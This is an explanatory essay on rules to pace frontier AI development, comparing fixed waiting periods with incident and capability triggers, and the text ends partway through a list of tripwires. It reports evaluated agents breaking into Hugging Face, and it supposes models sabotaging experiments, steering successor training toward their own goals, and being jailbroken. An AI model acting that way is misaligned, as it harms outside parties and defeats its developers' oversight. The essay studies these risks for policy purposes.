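# Fixed schedules and incident triggers in rules that pace AI development

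## What a pacing rule is and what can set it in motion

A pacing rule limits how fast the capabilities of frontier AI models may advance. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A government could impose a pacing rule by law, several companies could agree on one, or a single company could bind itself. The limits can follow a fixed schedule, starting, changing or ending after a set time regardless of what anyone has observed. They can also depend on triggers, so that they tighten after an accident, for example, or when a model's test score crosses a threshold. A schedule can delay harmless work or expire during a dangerous period, while a trigger may take effect too late or not at all.

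### Pacing, halting and ordinary safety rules

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs above a chosen level of capability. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and drafts policy for it. The newsletter Noahpinion defines pacing more simply as deliberately slowing AI development to allow time for precautions such as better security around biology labs.

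On either wording, a temporary pause counts as pacing, with the permitted speed set to zero for a while. Many of the people who made the word popular in 2026 mean something milder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has something milder still in mind. He would temporarily restrain an acceleration that he expects, which would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

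Ordinary safety standards mostly apply to a product's release, so a developer can sell a model once it passes its tests. They don't limit how soon a more capable model may follow, or cover models that the developer keeps for its own use. METR, an evaluation group, objected to this gap early on. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that internal use can create unacceptable risks, and that even a stored model is hazardous because someone could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly warns anyone who hopes to slow AI by holding back releases, as Anthropic did for more than four months with its Claude Mythos model. To slow AI, a delay has to cover development and internal use as well.

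Safety standards and pacing rules can overlap. A standard that stops training until the developer has protections in place slows frontier development whenever the protections are late, so in practice it works as a pacing rule.

### How pacing became a live question in 2026

Calls to slow AI predate the term "pacing". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He thinks this objection no longer applies to current models.

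Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the work of building more capable AI models, revived the question. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development if that process ran too fast. It used missile treaties as a loose model and gave few specifics. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down".

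On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprints the text and credits much of its success to this distinction between developing the tools and using them, since people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come.

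A letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures from AI staff on its first day (Stan, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), shows that 867 of those signers gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. By 12 August the total had reached 1,376 (Deseret News, 2026). Signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

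The signers were still a small minority of the workforce, and their share varied by company. In an early tally shared by thezvi, which used headcounts from LinkedIn, there were 546 signers from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google (1.9 percent). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent. Some critics thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, called it soft-pedalling.

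Two essays by Amodei moved the discussion from tools to rules. In September he proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments worldwide. His two reasons were recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but still rejected a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also revealed in that essay that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

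### The six parts of a rule

A pacing rule has six parts: what it limits, what starts or tightens the limit, what the response is, who decides, what someone must show before the restriction loosens (the release condition), and what happens if nobody acts.

One kind of pacing rule is a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before a new model may be used for a stated purpose. Amodei's speed limit, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is an example. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

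This rule therefore limits one use of a finished model. Other rules limit training, all internal use, the share of computing power that goes to research, or the assessed level of risk. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes barring every internal use except safety testing but letting the developer continue training, because developers would hand over fewer checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) for testing if each one delayed the next.

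A waiting period also needs a defined start. In annawang's version, it starts the day the developer files a hash of the model with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, which makes it hard to substitute another model later. Someone must also judge which models the rule covers. annawang would cover a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and would penalise a developer who wrongly claimed an exemption. Amodei's "significantly greater" calls for a similar judgment. Even a rule with a fixed waiting period therefore depends on measuring capability.

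The response is whatever changes once the condition holds, such as a ban on some activity, a longer wait, or a smaller allowance of computing power. It can vary in degree. annawang suggests a wait that begins at 10 days and may ratchet up to 90, on the grounds that problems in more capable models take longer to surface.

Pacing rules differ in who makes the decisions. A company that imposes a wait on itself also judges which of its models the wait applies to. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the legal wait, and would give the government the power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, subject to a well-defined administrative process. Lifland supports that power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls, given the state of risk assessment. In annawang's scheme, the auditor may end the wait early for a single named checkpoint to deal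 with a specific emergency, and a standards body then confirms or revokes the exception.

The condition for release can be the passing of time alone or proof of something, for instance that the developer has fixed a fault.

Pacing rules also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under Amodei's proposal, the wait expires on schedule unless the agency steps in, so an idle or overworked agency leaves the developer free to proceed. If a restriction stays until the developer proves its case, inaction by the agency keeps the restriction in place. If a limit begins only once an official declares that an incident has happened, an official who does nothing keeps the limit from taking effect.

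### Starting and ending are separate choices

The drafter of a pacing rule decides separately whether a date or evidence will start it and which of the two will end it. A single rule can therefore use both, although people often talk as if it must be either a calendar rule or an evidence rule.

No safety or security incident prompted Anthropic to postpone its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first large phase of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay therefore began on a date Anthropic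 chose, but its end depends on the company's own assessment of the evidence.

A rule can also take effect after an incident and end on a schedule. For example, a regulator might suspend training after a serious accident and let the suspension lapse after 90 days, regardless of what investigators had found by then. Waiting periods are a mild form of this structure, since they start when there is a new and more capable model and end after a fixed time.

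### Incidents, indicators and their errors

Two kinds of evidence can start or tighten a limit. An incident trigger changes the rule when a harmful event or near miss of a stated severity occurs. An indicator trigger changes it when a measurement crosses a threshold, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

Whether an incident sets off a pacing rule depends on how the rule words its trigger. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, as Amodei concedes, so a trigger based on deaths or financial losses would not have fired, though one that counted near misses might have.

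Both kinds of trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires without a serious danger, which means lost time and useful work. A missed alarm occurs when a danger arrives and the trigger doesn't fire. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better measurement.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model a single capability score. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a regulator had set a threshold of 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. Any decision would have risked either a false alarm or a missed one.

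Speed is even harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score on the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. On METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which tracks how long a task AI models can complete, the acceleration was 40 percent and came in October 2024. A trigger tied to one measure would therefore have had a different date and size from a trigger tied to the other. Nobody could have confirmed either change in the month it happened, because it takes a run of later scores to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

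That delay is part of the response lag, the total time from an event to the moment a restriction takes effect. The lag includes detection, reporting, decision and enforcement. Suppose a company needs 10 days to notice an incident and 3 to report it, officials need 30 to decide, and enforcement takes another 14. The restriction then takes effect after 57 days, almost as long as a 60-day waiting period. Real times could be much shorter or longer. A waiting period that already covers a model has no such lag, because the limit applies from the model's first day.

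### The main proposals, sorted

Apart from the 2023 letter and Amodei's proposal for law, three sets of terms need a word before the table.

Anthropic will adopt, "as an experiment", a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

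Lifland and colleagues offer the US government four options and would start with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70 percent for running models for outside customers and 25 percent for safety work. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety work, with limited exceptions. The third option, an alternative to those minimums, is a lag under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the most demanding option, independent assessors would enforce a ceiling on the assessed chance of catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

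An if-then commitment is a promise to stop work on a model that has a stated capability unless stated protections are in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. Companies have also pledged to develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", as quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025).

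| Proposal | What it limits | What starts or tightens it | What ends or loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Calendar: at once | Calendar: six months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model in capability research | Indicator: a newly trained model advances the frontier | Calendar: 14 days |
| Waiting period proposed for law | Use of a new model to enhance future frontier models | Indicator: a new model has significantly greater capabilities | Calendar: 60 to 90 days at first; an agency may lengthen it |
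| AI Futures Project: temporary pause | Any improvement of frontier capabilities | Government decision | Rules that allow training to resume are in place |
| AI Futures Project: computing minimums | Computing power left for capability research | Government decision; then indicator: capability measurements | Indicator: capability measurements |
| AI Futures Project: nine-month lag | Use of recent models in AI research | A new model finishes training | Calendar: about nine months |
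| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Assessed risk per month | Indicator: assessed risk reaches the cap | Indicator: assessed risk falls below the cap |
| If-then commitments | Further development or use of a model | Indicator: a stated capability appears without the stated protections | Evidence: the protections are in place |

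## The case for fixed dates and waiting periods

Supporters of calendar schedules want a limit in force before anyone knows whether it will matter. They think AI now changes faster than companies and governments can study it, so a rule that depends on proof of danger will usually come late. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The problem he described is one of speed, and it exists even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

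### Why fix the limit in advance

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives examples of AI development moving too fast for people to respond. Cyberdefenders may still be adjusting to Anthropic's Mythos model when a freely downloadable equivalent comes out. Congress may take longer to pass a bill than a company takes to build its next model. A regulator who relies on quarterly reports can miss what happens between them. More time would help in each case, whether or not the next model proves safe.

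With a fixed date, people also don't have to agree about danger. Two officials can disagree over whether the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was a near catastrophe or an embarrassing test failure, but they can easily check whether 60 days have passed. Leicht points out that someone could oppose every substantive safety requirement and still support pacing, because slower progress gives defenders time to react and makes heavier intervention less likely. A waiting period could therefore win support from people who would never agree on a list of incidents to use as triggers.

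Companies can also plan around a date. If they know when they start training how long the wait will be, they can book staff and computing power for safety tests. Unplanned stops are more disruptive. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might match or beat a sprint. That depends on whether the extra time would have prevented those setbacks, which is plausible but hard to show.

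Another advantage of a fixed wait is that finding an alarming fault doesn't lengthen it, so a company gains no time by hiding the fault. If each fault added days, the company would have a reason to search less thoroughly. Amodei's legal version gives up some of this advantage, because an agency could lengthen the wait and would presumably do so after hearing something worrying. A company could also gain by understating how capable its new model is, since only models with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait.

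Supporters usually add that a fixed wait is easy to check. An auditor who holds a dated fingerprint of the model knows when the wait began and when it ends. Checking that nobody used the model during the wait is much harder. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. He wants companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports. Without checks like these, outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's word that it followed the rule.

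### From one pause to repeated waits

The six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter is the best-known calendar schedule, and also the crudest. Thousands of people signed the letter and it got enormous press coverage, but according to *What's Happening Now*, a commentary on Anthropic's later proposal for a pause mechanism, it brought "essentially no change in the pace of frontier development".

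Even people who feared AI found the letter's request for a six-month pause hard to defend. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that when Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI later that year, nobody there would argue for a simple six-month pause. The letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for various stronger positions. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have stopped nothing. Amodei complained that researchers would have had too little to study. Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that he compared working on the alignment risks of 2023 models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

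Newer designs repeat the delay with each generation of models and block only one use of the new model. Safety researchers can therefore use the delay to study the model they are worried about, which they could not have done under a ban on training.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to draw a line somewhere along the spectrum of AI involvement in AI development. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei puts routine help at one end, such as writing code to filter training data, which AI models have done for years. At the other end, models build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. A regulator would struggle to sort every research task along this spectrum. A waiting period avoids most of that work by controlling when the newest model may be used for capability research of any kind.

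Anthropic's 14-day version allows use of the new model for safety and security work from the start. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He has also said that the wait may grow longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links investor pressure to keep releasing models with the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90. As a reason for urgency, the article mentions findings METR published in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

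The company's other step, postponing pretraining from November to January, is a one-off delay. Amodei says no incident prompted it, which makes it an example of a developer slowing down before harm at its own company, although his September essay had already cited the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a reason for everyone to slow down. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count doesn't show how many were serious. More than 100 further staff are now moving to safety work, including several of the most senior people in capability research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

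The nine-month lag from the AI Futures Project is the most demanding of these designs. If it were in force in early December 2026, a company could use a model for AI research only if that model had finished training by early March. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives an alternative definition, under which a company may use any model no more capable than those it trained nine months earlier. Researchers could then switch to a newer model that was cheaper or safer but no more capable.

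Lifland and colleagues give two reasons for such a long lag. It would lengthen the period in which AI takes over AI research, and it would delay the point at which the AIs doing that research could sabotage it or train the next model to serve their own goals instead of the developer's. The second reason explains why they want months rather than weeks. Two weeks gives people a chance to test a model, but a nine-month lag also keeps weaker models doing the research.

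### How much a wait slows development

Suppose a company needs *g* days to get from one generation of models to the next, and a waiting period of *w* days adds its full length to that time. Each generation then takes *g* + *w* days, and the pace of development falls by a fraction *w*/(*g* + *w*).

If a generation takes four months (120 days), a 90-day wait stretches it to 210 days and reduces the pace by about 43 percent (90/210). A 14-day wait reduces the pace by about 10 percent (14/134). If AI shortens the generation to one month, the same waits reduce the pace by about 75 and 32 percent.

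| Generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months (120 days) | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| Two months (60 days) | 19% slower | 50% slower | 60% slower |
| One month (30 days) | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

A fixed wait thus has a larger effect as development speeds up, and no official has to notice the acceleration or amend the rule. On these assumptions, it also limits how many generations a company can complete each year, however good its AI researchers become. The limit is about four with a 90-day wait and about 26 with a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". However, each generation could still bring a bigger improvement than the last.

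### Why the real delay would be smaller

In practice, the wait would lengthen each generation by less than its full duration, because the company would keep working. Its staff could still use the previous model and run small experiments, and under most versions of the rule they could also continue training.

The size of this effect depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make research 20 percent faster than the old one does, researchers using the old model during a 90-day wait finish work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 15 days. A four-month generation then takes 135 days and the pace falls by 11 percent, far less than 43 percent. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the wait delays them by 45 days and the pace falls by 27 percent. A waiting period therefore slows developers most when the new model is a large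 improvement, which is also when supporters of the waiting period most want the extra time.

Gould and Bostock estimated the total effect using the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI research might accelerate. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They say the delays are modest because research continues on the best model already in use, "which is only slightly behind".

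Häggström calculates that Anthropic's wait would delay AI development by 84 days if all progress stopped for 14 days in each of six more generations, an assumption he considers generous. The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives 360 days, nearly three times the simulated delay.

Lifland reports broadly similar results. He projects that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, he expects delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. His figures and those of Gould and Bostock rest on modelling by the same organisation, so his don't independently confirm theirs.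 If the figures are even roughly right, Amodei's proposal would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" that he hoped in September to gain from pacing.

Limits on computing power may provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that holding capability research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. elifland and romeo rate such caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag helps in the longer term.

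Anthropic's six-week postponement looks smallest on this measure. Lifland's modelling suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this figure is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. I don't think these claims conflict, because a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

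### Arbitrary numbers and bad timing

The proposed delays run from 10 days to nine months, and all of them are guesses. Häggström finds Anthropic's figure absurdly small. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only sensible thing to do is stop. Amodei answers that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland wants much longer waits but also sees some value in 14 days as practice.

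A drafter can improve on a round number by basing the length of a waiting period on what the time is for. For instance, annawang proposes a wait that would lengthen over time to catch problems that appear only when many agents work together, when tasks run for a long time or when a model has memory. Someone still has to estimate how long tests for these problems take, but testers can investigate that.

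Timing is a more serious difficulty. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a fixed pause precisely, because nobody knows when the critical period will come. A pause that comes too early falls when safety work is less useful, and it stops people from learning where the danger lies. The essay favours limits that officials can adjust, such as caps that rise at a variable rate. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" just before dangerous AI arrives, but concedes that we might not recognise the moment.

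This objection is strong against a single pause like the one proposed in 2023. It is weaker against a wait that applies to every significantly better model, since the wait would include the dangerous one. Developers would lose some time on all the harmless models, although customers and safety researchers could use them meanwhile.

A fixed wait can also be too short, and its supporters have a weaker answer to this objection. Suppose a tester discovers on day 89 that a model has been sabotaging experiments. A plain 90-day rule would still let the model start work on its successor two days later. Amodei would let an agency extend the wait, and separately proposes capability thresholds that block models that lack matching safety improvements. Both proposals are sensible, but they work by responding to evidence, so adopting them means accepting that a fixed wait is not enough by itself.

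### Progress stored up during a delay

If a government stops companies from training large models, chips still get faster and researchers still find better methods. When the ban ends, companies can use all of that at once. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a main reason to think a six-month pause could do harm, since one giant jump would replace gradual progress, in which people find faults while systems are still fairly simple. Leicht, who is sympathetic to pacing, also thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position.

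AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions that must both hold for the jump to occur. First, the restriction must end suddenly, or companies must evade it. Second, progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would otherwise have been. A limit that loosens slowly does not meet the first condition.

Waiting periods also do fairly well on this test. Each model's wait ends separately, so restrictions don't lift for the whole industry on the same day. One of annawang's reasons for letting training continue during the wait is that better methods would otherwise pile up unused.

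The nine-month lag is more vulnerable to a sudden end. If a court struck it down, researchers could switch in a day from nine-month-old models to the newest ones, skipping those in between. Lawmakers could phase out the lag a month at a time, but they can't guarantee that it will end that way.

A temporary limit might also last longer than intended. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. He feared that an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, releasing the progress it had held back, or require ever harsher international pressure to sustain. An expiry date offers some protection against this, provided that legislators don't keep renewing the rule.

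### Leaders, followers and rivals abroad

A voluntary wait puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Astral Codex Ten made this point about the 2023 pause, which the companies most concerned about safety were the most likely to obey. This disadvantage also helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. Häggström thinks this reasoning is indefensible because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do.

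A law would spread the burden more evenly, but how evenly depends heavily on its wording. If only models that advance the overall frontier have to wait, a company in second place could catch up with the leader without waiting. A lag that compares each company's models with its own earlier ones would largely preserve the companies' order, because the leader's nine-month-old model is probably still better than its competitor's. elifland and romeo also discuss a freeze, under which nobody may use a model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. Followers could reach that level while the leader stayed there, so a freeze would tend to close the gap.

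No American law binds companies in China. Parekh reports that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay. If Chinese companies kept up their speed, that delay would use up about a third to two-thirds of a lead of that size.

Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too. Those companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, so an American slowdown would leave them with less capable models to copy and worse methods to steal. Parrack adds that the slowdown would give American companies time to protect their secrets. Without that protection, a rival could take much of the lead overnight.

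Parrack's main argument is about computing power. The US has roughly nine times as much as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks the company's advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. America could then match Chinese research with a fraction of its computers and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary use. This reasoning supports a cap on computing power better than a waiting period, because a waiting period restricts which models researchers may use, however many computers they have.

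A waiting period should be judged by comparing the American models that have finished their wait with the newest Chinese ones. With a lead of six months or more, an American model that has waited 90 days should still be ahead. A nine-month-old model might not be, and American researchers could then have weaker tools than their Chinese competitors. Lifland doesn't think any purely domestic schedule can avoid this problem. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.

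## The case for triggers: incidents and measured indicators

A calendar schedule slows harmless models along with dangerous ones. People who prefer triggers want a reason before they restrict anything, but they disagree about what it should be. Some would wait for an incident, because voters and legislators rarely accept burdensome rules until they have seen harm. Others fear that the first serious incident could do irreversible harm, so they would act on measurements of what models can do.

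### Waiting for visible harm

The argument for incident triggers begins with the difficulty of winning public consent for a limit before people have seen serious harm. A limit on frontier development costs companies revenue, keeps products from customers and alarms officials who worry about China. Legislators have to defend it to people who may never have seen AI do anything worse than make a mistake. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Two hobbits urge him to fight an army that is cutting down his forest, but in the film version he goes to war only after he sees the stumps.

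A visible disaster might change what legislators can pass. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, but says political will "might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world". Leicht expects an attempt to pace AI development soon, possibly because misuse and loss-of-control incidents keep happening.

Incidents also show which failures are real. Before anything goes wrong, a regulator has to choose among dozens of imagined dangers and may restrict the wrong activity. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed that agents under evaluation could attack an outside company. A regulator could then require stronger isolation for such tests without restricting other AI research. Investigators can sometimes find causes too. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic says it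 has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards) contributed to some recent incidents. A company that knows this can fix the environments, which a general speed limit wouldn't do.

Supporters also point out that an incident trigger causes almost no delay while nothing goes wrong. If a 90-day waiting period causes a net delay of 15 days for each four-month generation of models, it slows development by about 40 days a year. If a serious incident has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, a law that suspends training for 180 days after one causes an expected delay of 18 days a year, and in most years the delay is zero. This comparison leaves out the damage from the incident itself, some of which a slower pace might have prevented.

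An objection to the argument from consent is that people who refuse restrictions until they have seen harm might also refuse a law that promises restrictions later. The best reply is that a promise is easier to accept than an immediate restriction. A legislator who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely gives up little by voting for a rule that only a disaster would activate.

### Why policy changes suddenly

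Political scientists have long tried to explain why governments neglect a problem for years and then act within months. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport in and around the US government. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems people want solved, proposals specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics lets advocates join them. The window usually closes quickly, so the advocates who succeed tend to be those who already have a proposal ready.

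A disaster can open a window for policy change, but Kingdon thought it rarely does so alone. It usually has to confirm an existing worry or be one of a series. Officials also discover problems when a routine statistic changes, so a measurement can open a window without a disaster. Some windows open on schedule, for instance when a programme comes up for renewal.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Such an event gives critics of existing policy fresh evidence and puts pressure on its defenders to justify it. The effect depends heavily on whether an organised community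 of experts and advocates is ready to use the event.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident fits much of this definition, since it was sudden, unusual and suggested that worse could follow. Many other AI failures would not fit, because they happen inside a company and the public may never hear about them. An incident trigger therefore needs a reporting requirement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes legislation that would make companies "publicly disclose serious incidents" attributed to a frontier model. Amodei also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

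In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied whole policy areas over decades. They argued that a small group of officials, legislators and industry representatives can control an issue for a long time, helped by a favourable public image of it. While this "policy monopoly" lasts, the group absorbs or deflects complaints, and policy barely changes. If the public image worsens, critics take the issue to courts, state governments or other committees of Congress. Each success attracts more attention and more critics, and policy can then change a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

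Their history of American nuclear power complicates the argument for waiting. They found that support for the industry had started to collapse well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. If AI policy works the same way, an incident will have the greatest effect where critics have already spent years building expertise and finding allies.

All three theories explain when governments pay attention and act, but none implies that the resulting policy will be wise. Leicht warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms of pacing now, policymakers "will reach for a flawed version tomorrow". The theories give supporters of incident triggers a reason to write the rule in advance and have it take effect only after an incident.

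### If-then commitments and tripwires

Incident triggers work best for dangers that cause small incidents first. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. The first cases might prompt banks to invest in detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses grew too large. Lifland and colleagues note that assessing a danger after the event doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible, so incident triggers are poorly suited to dangers of that kind.

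Indicator triggers are meant for those dangers. The best-developed kind is the if-then commitment, which stops work on a capable model until its protections are ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and works through one example in detail in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

The example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. If the model could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, the commitment restricts how its developer may deploy and store it. The developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, because users can often get round a model's trained refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, a practice called jailbreaking. The developer may store it only where terrorists would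 be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development as soon as there are warning signs, since a company that has finished the model already has something it can't safely store.

The ideal experiment to find out whether a model had reached this point would have amateurs with basic equipment try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but that is out of the question. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a human expert advise the volunteers by text, find out where the advice helps most, and then check whether a model can answer the same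 questions. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still and only asked models questions about chemistry and biology. Developers can be reassured by a poor score on an easy test, but they need a harder test after a good score, because it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

Triggers are appealing partly because people can support them without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will think the commitment urgent, while someone who expects none will think it requires little more than some testing. Companies can also use the list of conditions to plan. If a company expects a dangerous capability in two years, it knows how long it has to improve its security.

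Karnofsky calls the capability that activates a commitment a tripwire, and suggests six:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
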